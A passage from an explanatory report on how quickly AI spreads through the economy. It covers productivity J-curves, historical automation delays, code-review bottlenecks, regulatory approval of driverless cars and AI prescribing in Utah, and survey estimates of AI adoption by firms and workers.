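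The losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster afterwards, but that comparison includes only firms that survived. In their summary in *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) say the recovery depended on investment in data systems, retraining and redesigned processes.

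Research by Wang and colleagues suggests that firms can hire some of the skills they need to reorganise work around AI. They followed AI workers' moves between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023, using 460 million job records. Companies became more productive when they hired AI staff from firms that had invested heavily in AI, but only if those firms also had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments. Workers from such firms seem to know how to fit AI into a business as well as how to build it.

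The evidence for large companies is weaker. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score 510 large American companies from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on what they wrote about AI in their annual filings from 2016 to 2025. Companies in the early stages had profit margins about 1 to 3 percentage points lower than companies that did not use AI. Companies with deeply embedded AI had margins about 6 points higher than non-users, a large difference when the average margin is 12%.

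That looks like a J-curve, but the evidence for the dip is weak. The dip appears only outside the technology sector, and it was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies with others in the same sector and year. The higher margins at the top score were more robust, although only 19 companies outside technology had reached that score. Yu and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. A company with high profits can more easily afford to rebuild its operations around AI, and it may also be more willing to tell shareholders that AI is central to its success.

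Yu and colleagues conclude that AI use has no significant link with revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. But companies exploring or piloting AI had revenue per employee about 4 to 5% lower than companies that did not use it, a statistically significant difference that mostly held within sectors. Companies with deeply embedded AI were close to the level of non-users, with no clear difference. If this pattern is real, productivity dipped and recovered but has not yet risen above its starting level, so the higher profits must have come from something else, such as lower costs per dollar of revenue.

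### Telephone operators and football makers

Reorganising can be slow even when a firm has plenty of money and the machine works. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines the case of AT&T, the American telephone company, where telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Inventors had developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing operators with it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish.

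Telephone operators were hard to replace mainly because they did much more than connect calls. They also helped callers who had the wrong number and recorded what to charge for long-distance calls. To replace them, AT&T had to put dials on its customers' telephones, change the numbering and teach people to dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation began only after the company and the switching equipment had been adapted to each other.

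Automatic telephone switching was at first profitable only in larger markets. Calls were much harder to connect by hand in big cities because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers. A thousand customers can form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand can form about 50 million. Smaller places adopted automatic switching as equipment became cheaper and their exchanges grew.

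Sometimes the people who would have to use a technology have good reasons to oppose it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a clear case among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers cut the panels for each ball from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a cutting die that fitted more panels onto each sheet and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all of these firms would have saved money by using the die, but few were using it after 15 months.

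Most firms paid their cutters by the piece. The new die slowed the cutters down at first, so they earned less, while the firm kept all the savings on material. Some cutters told the owners that the die didn't work well. Owners who believed them had no reason to change the pay rules, which left the cutters with no incentive to admit that the die worked.

Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment. At randomly chosen firms that had received the die, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's pay if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was tiny compared with what a firm could save over the years, so a small change in incentives was enough to overcome a serious obstacle. However, the number of firms was small and most employers don't pay by the piece, so the experiment is strong evidence that workers' incentives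 can hold back adoption, but not that this is common.

### Programming and the steps after it

Programming is a good current test because AI is very good at it and developers keep detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were probably not much worse than the old ones, although some faults take a long time to show up. But some developers may have split their work into smaller changes to meet the target.

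Usable software is better evidence of output than code changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the upper figure, developers did about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (2.8/1.3). Downloads did not rise in line with coding activity either.

The work between writing code and releasing it probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone has to check each change, test it together with everyone else's changes, fix what breaks and approve the release. Suppose a team used to write 20 changes a week and spend an hour reviewing each one. With AI it writes 40, but its reviewers have only 26 hours a week for reviews. The team can then release 26 changes a week, 30% more than before, and its backlog grows by 14 a week.

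*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 studies and reports on AI in programming, including data on more than 10,000 developers. The number of changes that passed review and joined the main code rose by 98% and review time rose by 91%, but the organisations delivered no more than before. If each change spent 91% longer in review, almost four times as many changes were in review at any moment as before (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8).

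Farrag describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so that result is out of date. The time needed to check code is a more lasting problem, because a better model also produces more code to check.

These teams had mostly put AI into a process they had designed for code written by people, much as mill owners once put a motor where the steam engine had stood. Farrag recommends that developers write down exactly what a program must do before AI writes the code, and then turn that description into automatic tests. People would then check the description and look less closely at the code. Teams could also let AI do more of the reviewing. Either change could move the bottleneck to another step, such as deciding what to build or persuading customers to use it.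 The weak growth in downloads suggests that demand already limits some of the gains.

### Could evidence refute the J-curve?

The J-curve predicts a dip followed by a rise, so almost any result in the first few years fits it. Low productivity could mean that firms are making valuable investments that nobody counts, or that the technology isn't much use.

After Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, economists argued about why. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes three explanations: the statistics were missing real gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains would come after a long and costly transition. David favoured the last and, after a decade of debate, had seen no evidence to change his mind. From 1988 to 1996, American total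 factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year. David also expected a transition to make productivity harder to measure, which made his explanation even harder to disprove.

The accounting has the same weakness. In the example of the 100-worker firm, two years of work on new processes counted as $2 million of investment because it cost that much. If output had merely returned to $10 million in the third year, the new processes would have been worth nothing and the dip would have been a real loss. Nobody could have known this from the first two years' figures. Share prices would help only if investors could tell in advance which reorganisations would succeed.

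Comparisons between firms or industries are more useful. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganise should eventually overtake similar firms that bought the same technology and changed nothing else. Electrification roughly fits this prediction, since the industries that electrified most also gained most in output per unit of capital. The football experiment is better controlled because Atkin and colleagues chose at random which firms' workers got the payment. It supports the claim that a firm's organisation can slow the adoption of a profitable technology, but it did not test whether productivity dips first.

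Forecasts based on the J-curve should include a date. Barr assumes that most of the costs of adopting AI come in the first 12 to 18 months and that the benefits build up over 24 to 42 months, but also notes that the lag can last 20 to 30 years for major technologies. The shorter period can be tested soon, because it implies that large companies that were piloting AI in 2025 should be ahead of comparable companies by about 2029, in revenue per employee as well as profit. If they aren't, their uncounted investment was probably worth much less than it cost.

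## Safety approval and liability

Even after a hospital buys an AI system, connects it to its records and reorganises its clinics around it, the law may forbid the system to prescribe drugs. Spending more money does little to speed up approval. Regulators want evidence of safety, and the most convincing evidence builds up only as people use the product. They also tend to approve a product for one use in one place, so a company has to apply again for each new use or place. Someone also has to agree to pay for the product's mistakes, which is hard when nobody can estimate the cost.

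### Who pays for mistakes

Handing a task to a machine makes sense when the saving exceeds the expected cost of errors:

s > e × D

Here s is the saving per task, e is the chance of a serious error, and D is the damage such an error causes. If a program that drafts office letters saves $5 a letter, and one letter in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs $500 to fix, the expected cost of errors is 50 cents a letter, so the program is worth using. If a program that prescribes drugs saves $50 a patient, and one prescription in 10,000 does $1 million of harm, the expected cost is $100, twice the saving, even though this program makes serious errors a tenth as often. To break even, it would have to make only one such error in 20,000 prescriptions.

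Office workers can catch many mistakes before they cause harm, but a collision can't be undone. Machines that can injure people therefore spread first in places with few people. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines. Amazon's picking robot Vulcan handles items at close to human speed, but in a zone that people don't enter.

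Even when it doesn't control a machine, software in medicine, law and finance can lead to a wrong drug, a lost case or a market crash. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Doctors who rely on AI are subject to malpractice law and professional codes as well as the rules for medical devices.

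These rules apply to particular uses, so AI can spread quickly through one part of a job and slowly through another. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as typing up dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

### How many miles prove a car safe?

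In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is lower.

Start with cars that never kill anyone. If their true death rate were λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be about exp(−λn). A clean record is convincing at the usual 95% level once cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

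n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years just to show that they are no worse than human drivers.

Showing that they are better takes far longer. Write λ0 for the human death rate and λ1 for the cars' true rate. The distance needed is:

n = λ1 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ0 − λ1))²

The first constant keeps the chance of wrongly calling the cars safer at 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars' death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect, and a halved death rate would take about 1.1 billion.

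Fleets are now much larger than a hundred. Four thousand cars on the same nonstop schedule would cover 275 million miles in under four months, and 11 billion in about 13 years. Real cars have to charge and wait for passengers, so they would take longer.

Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so tests based on them finish sooner. Testing for a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. But a car that has fewer minor crashes won't necessarily have fewer fatal ones, and it is debatable how many of the old miles still count after a major software update. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone before they sell to the public. They recommended limited pilots, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

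Regulators want evidence before they allow large fleets, but collecting that evidence requires large fleets. Companies and regulators have mostly dealt with this by expanding in steps.

### Driverless cars since 2005

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a desert race in the United States with nobody aboard |
| 2009 | Google starts testing self-driving cars on public roads, with a person ready to take over |
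| 2015 | A passenger rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin, Texas |
| 2018 | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, starts a paid service in Phoenix, Arizona, mostly with safety drivers |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix |
| 2022 | Baidu's Apollo Go starts a paid driverless service in Wuhan, China |
| 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco |

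By October 2026 Waymo was operating about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas and preparing to enter another dozen cities (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

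Fleet sizes give a rough estimate of the number of rides nationally. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, which works out at no more than about 170 rides per car each week. If cars elsewhere are equally busy, a national fleet of 4,000 provides up to 680,000 rides a week. Herger asks in the headline whether the total is 4 million a month. That would require about 230 rides per car each week, which looks too high.

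According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Apollo Go was in 30 cities worldwide by October, and its cars had driven themselves more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles). It was only testing in some of those cities. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or 2.6 million a week. If each ride takes 10 kilometres of driving, including the empty trip to the passenger, that is about 260,000 rides a week, or fewer if much of the distance was testing.

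### What held the cars back

Before 2020 the main obstacle to driverless cars was probably the technology. Arizona welcomed them from 2015 and imposed few legal barriers, yet Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public there until 2020. Waymo spent some of that time on its own safety checks, but it would have had little reason to wait if it had been sure of its cars.

The gap between Waymo's launches in Phoenix in 2020 and San Francisco in 2023 gives a rough upper limit on how long California's permits delayed Waymo. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive, so the permits alone probably accounted for less than three years.

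Supply matters more now. Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That would mean doubling the fleet about every six months. The world's car plants make 16,000 ordinary cars in less than two hours, but Waymo has to fit each of its cars with sensors and computers, and it also needs staff who can help the cars remotely.

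Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reports that Apollo Go has to set up pick-up points, charging and repairs again in each new city. The fleet must be large enough to keep waits short, but not so large that the cars take riders from one another. Each Chinese city also decides whether cars may run without a driver, which roads they may use, whether they may charge fares and how many cars the company may add.

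Once a service is running, it can grow quickly. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Technical and regulatory delays can also be hard to separate. Wuhan was the showcase for Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Baidu said in August 2025 that each car's revenue there covered its direct running costs. In late March 2026 many of the cars stalled at once, and the company stopped taking paid orders across the city. The fault was technical, but regulators then ordered industry-wide checks, and several other companies slowed their expansion. In November Apollo Go was still running road tests in one Wuhan district to prepare for a phased return.

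Most other robots are still held back more by what they can do than by a lack of permission. Rivière and Denain found that robots still can't cook a full meal or clean a whole kitchen. Delivery robots and drones are more like driverless cars, in that they already serve paying customers but only in small zones.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Software can face the same kind of delay even though it needs no factory or depot. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI chooses from a list of approved treatments, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The program could presumably serve every American with a phone, but Utah has allowed it only for adults in the state, only for creams and other treatments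 applied to the skin, and not for severe acne.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a three-stage pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

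The reasoning behind the road-death figures also shows that such numbers are limited evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, 100 patients without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. Showing an error rate below one in 20,000, the break-even point in the earlier example, would take about 60,000 patients without a serious error. Utah can reasonably begin with much weaker evidence because a badly chosen acne cream usually does little harm, but a company that wanted to prescribe heart drugs would need far more.

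*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's contract with Nolla, bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under the laws that Utah hasn't waived. The contract covers only the services that Nolla listed in its proposal.

An earlier pilot shows that companies may not move through the stages quickly. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, which should be easier to approve than new ones. To allow it, Utah made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing and remote prescribing, among others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, the state office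 reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no solid evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves federal questions open, such as whether the program is a medical device and needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

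### Is there a speed limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that safety concerns already slow AI severely wherever mistakes can do serious harm, and will continue to do so. This is part of their broader argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They cite regulation such as the FDA's oversight of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, but also argue that safety limits how fast AI can learn through practice. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but practice puts people at risk, so developers could expand it only gradually, and the process took over two decades.

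One example of why caution is sensible is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected conclusions doctors had already reached.

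Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, which they attribute largely to safety. This is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, because simple formulas often predict such outcomes about as well as complicated models, so many agencies may have had little to gain from switching.

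The record of driverless cars suggests that safety does limit how fast automation spreads, but unevenly. Safety concerns kept the cars in small trials for years, and then Waymo expanded from one city to 15 metropolitan areas in about six years. Regulators can also slow adoption more than safety requires. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a credible concern that the rules for high-risk AI have become too burdensome.

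### Competition between states and countries

A common reply is that no single regulator can hold a technology back for long, because companies will start wherever the rules are loosest, and governments elsewhere will see the results and worry about falling behind. Utah openly competes on regulation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes the state's regulatory relief as putting Utah at the forefront of AI policy and setting a benchmark for the nation. Waymo's history also fits the argument, since the company opened to the public in Arizona three years before it could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

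Competition does more to speed up a technology's first use than its general use. Utah has about 1% of the American population, and Nolla needs permission elsewhere to reach the rest. A good safety record in Utah would help, but other states' medical boards might want their own trials, just as Apollo Go still had to test in London after years in Wuhan. Failures can also slow down companies that had nothing to do with them, as happened after the cars stalled in Wuhan.

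The pressure to match looser rules elsewhere also depends on whether customers can buy from the places that have them. A country that lets robots run its factories with few restrictions can export the goods, and stricter countries will lose sales until they respond. Taxi rides have to be supplied locally, so a city that bans driverless taxis doesn't lose passengers to a city that allows them, such as Phoenix.

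## How fast AI and robots are spreading now

Chatbots can spread quickly through offices because most office work needs no regulator's approval and workers already have devices that run them. Estimates from the past year or so of the share of firms using AI range from 18% to nearly 90%, largely because researchers count different things.

### Counting firms, workers and payments

The lowest estimate of the share of firms using AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in the same months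 and found that 69% of firms used AI.

Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' spending, measures adoption by payments. It counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample met that test in September 2026. It also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function.

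*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note published in April, compares three American surveys and discusses why they disagree. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 18% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| The same answers, weighted by employment | 32% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
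| US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% | Nov 2025 |
| US firms that use language models, according to executives, weighted by employment | 54% | Nov 2025 |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | 55.9% | Sept 2026 |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | 69% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| US firms that use AI, according to executives, weighted by employment | 78% | Nov 2025 |
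| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

Weighting makes a large difference because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 employees use AI more often and provide most of the jobs. The next table combines Allen's figures on firm sizes with adoption rates from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which charts Census data up to early October 2026.

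| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

These rates average about 23% across firms and about 34% across jobs. The second number is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, and many of those workers may never use it themselves.

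Differences in the units the surveys sample and count can't explain most of their disagreement, although Allen thinks they are probably the main reason for it. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, but American executives' answers come to 78% on the same basis, so weighting explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

The wording of the question probably matters more. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and 10% said yes that September. In November it began asking about use in any business function, and 17.3% said yes, as Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, points out. The executives seem to have answered questions about specific uses, such as generating text or images, which would remind them of small uses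 they might overlook if asked a general question. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

The Census survey has weaknesses too. Only about 10% of firms responded while it included the detailed AI questions, according to a poster by Bonney and colleagues, though that was still about 117,000 businesses. In Allen's note, 10 to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Employees can also use a chatbot even if their firm hasn't adopted AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used generative AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using AI as a business.

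Ramp's figure is the hardest to generalise because its customers are probably keener on new software than most firms. The figure leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains. If Ramp's customers were typical, the share paying for AI would be lower than the share using it, which the Census Bureau put at about 24% in September, but Ramp's figure was more than twice as high. The St. Louis Fed therefore overstates the result by describing it as more than half of all businesses.

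McKinsey's sample is also unusual, since 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. A respondent at a company of that size can answer yes even if only one department uses AI regularly.

### Growth during 2026

The Census Bureau's measure of AI use is flawed, but it can still show the trend from November 2025 to early October 2026, because the wording of the question stayed the same. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results. Over that period, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. Adoption sped up, with the share rising by 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks and by 5.1 in the next 22.

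Growth over the whole period corresponds to a logistic curve with a steepness k of about 0.5 a year, which takes about nine years to climb from 10% to 90%. If adoption stayed on that curve, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. Growth since May has been faster, with k at about 0.7, which would bring those dates forward to the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2031. Both projections assume that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI, and the data can't yet show whether that is true.

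Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption over short periods. In the winter survey, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate in July was just under that. Goldschlag found that firms had also anticipated the faster growth that began in early 2025.

The Census Bureau has since changed the question again, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

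AI adoption varies a lot between industries. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI in the spring, compared with about 14% in retail. In health care and social assistance, the rate was 27.6% in October, slightly above the national average, even though regulators restrict much of what AI may do in medicine. Much of this use is presumably for paperwork that needs no approval.

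Executives expect much less growth than the Census trend suggests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that in a later survey, covering seven countries between May and July 2026, a net share of only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. But most firms already use AI under the executives' looser definition, so few are left to start. Depending on the definition, the same economy can appear near the top or the bottom of an S-curve.

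### Workers and consumers

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems by asking people about their own use. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. They report in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that the share using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) rose from 45% at the start to 62% in May 2026. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%.

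Stanford's monitor reports that nearly 90% of AI users use it every week, but only a quarter of them, or about 15% of adults, use it daily. Of the three surveys of AI use at work that the monitor tracks, two show continued growth and one shows a recent decline.

In the euro area, the share of workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to European Central Bank research described in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office but is yet to transform productivity* (2026). The bank's November analysis found that 44% used it at least weekly and about 18% daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). These rates are higher than the American ones but don't show that Europe is ahead, because the American survey covers only generative AI and Stanford's monitor shows American firms with the highest adoption of the seven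 countries.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares how quickly people adopted generative AI and earlier technologies, starting from each one's first mass-market product. Workers adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer, and overall use grew faster than that of either the computer or the internet.

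The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the internet reached 20% of people after two years and the personal computer did so after three, while generative AI reached nearly 40% of American adults by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched. In the economists' current series, the figure for August 2024 is 45%.

Generative AI has kept its lead over the personal computer in how fast it spreads at work. Goldschlag cites Census figures showing that 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984 and 49.8% in 1997. If that share grew at a steady rate between those dates, it reached 45% in about 1994, thirteen years after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. Generative AI reached the same share in three and a half years.

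But generative AI was much easier to start using. Someone who wanted a personal computer in 1984 had to buy a machine, while ChatGPT was free to try and ran on computers and phones that people already owned. Its spread depended on decades of earlier spending on those devices and on the internet. One would expect the number of users to rise quickly when a program costs so little to try, so the fast rise doesn't show that people find generative AI more useful than they found computers.

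Counts of users also don't measure how much each person uses the technology. An employer who bought an expensive computer in 1984 presumably wanted someone to use it for much of the day, but a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week also counts as a user. Even computers took about 15 years after 1981 to produce their productivity boom, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

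### How much work people do with AI

Most users still do only a small part of their work with AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Among the firms that Bonney and colleagues classed as adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. The most common function was sales and marketing, followed by strategy and IT.

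Bick, Blandin and Deming measured how deeply workers use AI by surveying nearly 14,000 of them between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation and asked which ones the worker did, and which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But workers using AI for a task outnumbered those doing it without AI in fewer than 3% of tasks. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also describes adoption as widespread but shallow, based on a survey of American executives.

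The type of work explains only part of who uses AI. A common way to predict adoption is to rate how much of a job AI could do. This method predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would be using AI, but only 16.8% were, probably because they handle private records. Special education teachers used it about twice as much as predicted. Among people who do similar tasks, some use AI for far more of them than others, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference.

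Experience seems to explain more. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Bick, Blandin and Deming infer that learning to use AI takes effort, and that people who have made the effort find further uses for it. If so, users should keep applying AI to more of their tasks for years after the number of users levels off. But the people who started first may have been those with the most to gain, in which case later users may never catch up.

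So far most firms report no effect from AI on jobs or productivity. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same about productivity. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) collects similar Census results. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The proportions were almost the same two years earlier.

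Deeper use of AI may have larger effects on employment. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall in firms that used AI in more of their functions or spent more on changing their operations around it. After accounting for those two factors, they found no link between workers' own use of AI and falling employment. This is a correlation, and firms already planning to cut staff may have been more eager to bring in AI.

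Workers report larger benefits than executives do. In the European Central Bank's survey, the typical AI user reported saving three hours a week, or nearly 8% of working time. If half of all workers use AI and save that much, the total is about 4% of working time, which executives should notice. Users may be overestimating their savings, as programmers in one earlier trial did, or they may be keeping the saved time for themselves.

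Executives expect larger effects soon. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. American employees answering the same questions expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

### Heavier use, revenue and forecasts

Among some of the leading adopters, AI use is growing much faster in depth than in breadth. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, in *How Organizations Use AI*. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers, but it gave them usage records that surveys can't match. The number of tokens the product generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold in firms that had already adopted it by June 2025.

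Total use grew sevenfold from June to March. Use by existing customers grew almost fourfold and new customers accounted for the rest, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Tokens are an imperfect measure of useful work, because a model that writes longer answers produces more of them without necessarily doing more for the user.

Revenue has also grown much faster than the number of users. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts about AI against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

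*AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress, also underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion by Todd's estimate. That estimate fits Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which comes to $68 billion a year.

Forecasters underestimated AI's share of work too. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Since about 41% of American workers were using generative AI at the time, this suggests that it assisted with roughly 14% of those workers' tasks. Todd forecasts that AI will assist with 12% of all work tasks by 2027, which would require more people to start using AI and current users to rely on it more.

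The largest errors were about what AI could do. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He was more optimistic than most forecasters. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Someone who had known in early 2025 how capable AI would become might well have expected a larger effect. High AI revenue is compatible with a small effect, because a few groups of heavy users could account for much of it. Allen suggests that demand from areas such as software engineering might be enough to justify the investment in AI, even if most other workers use it little.

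### Robots in productive use

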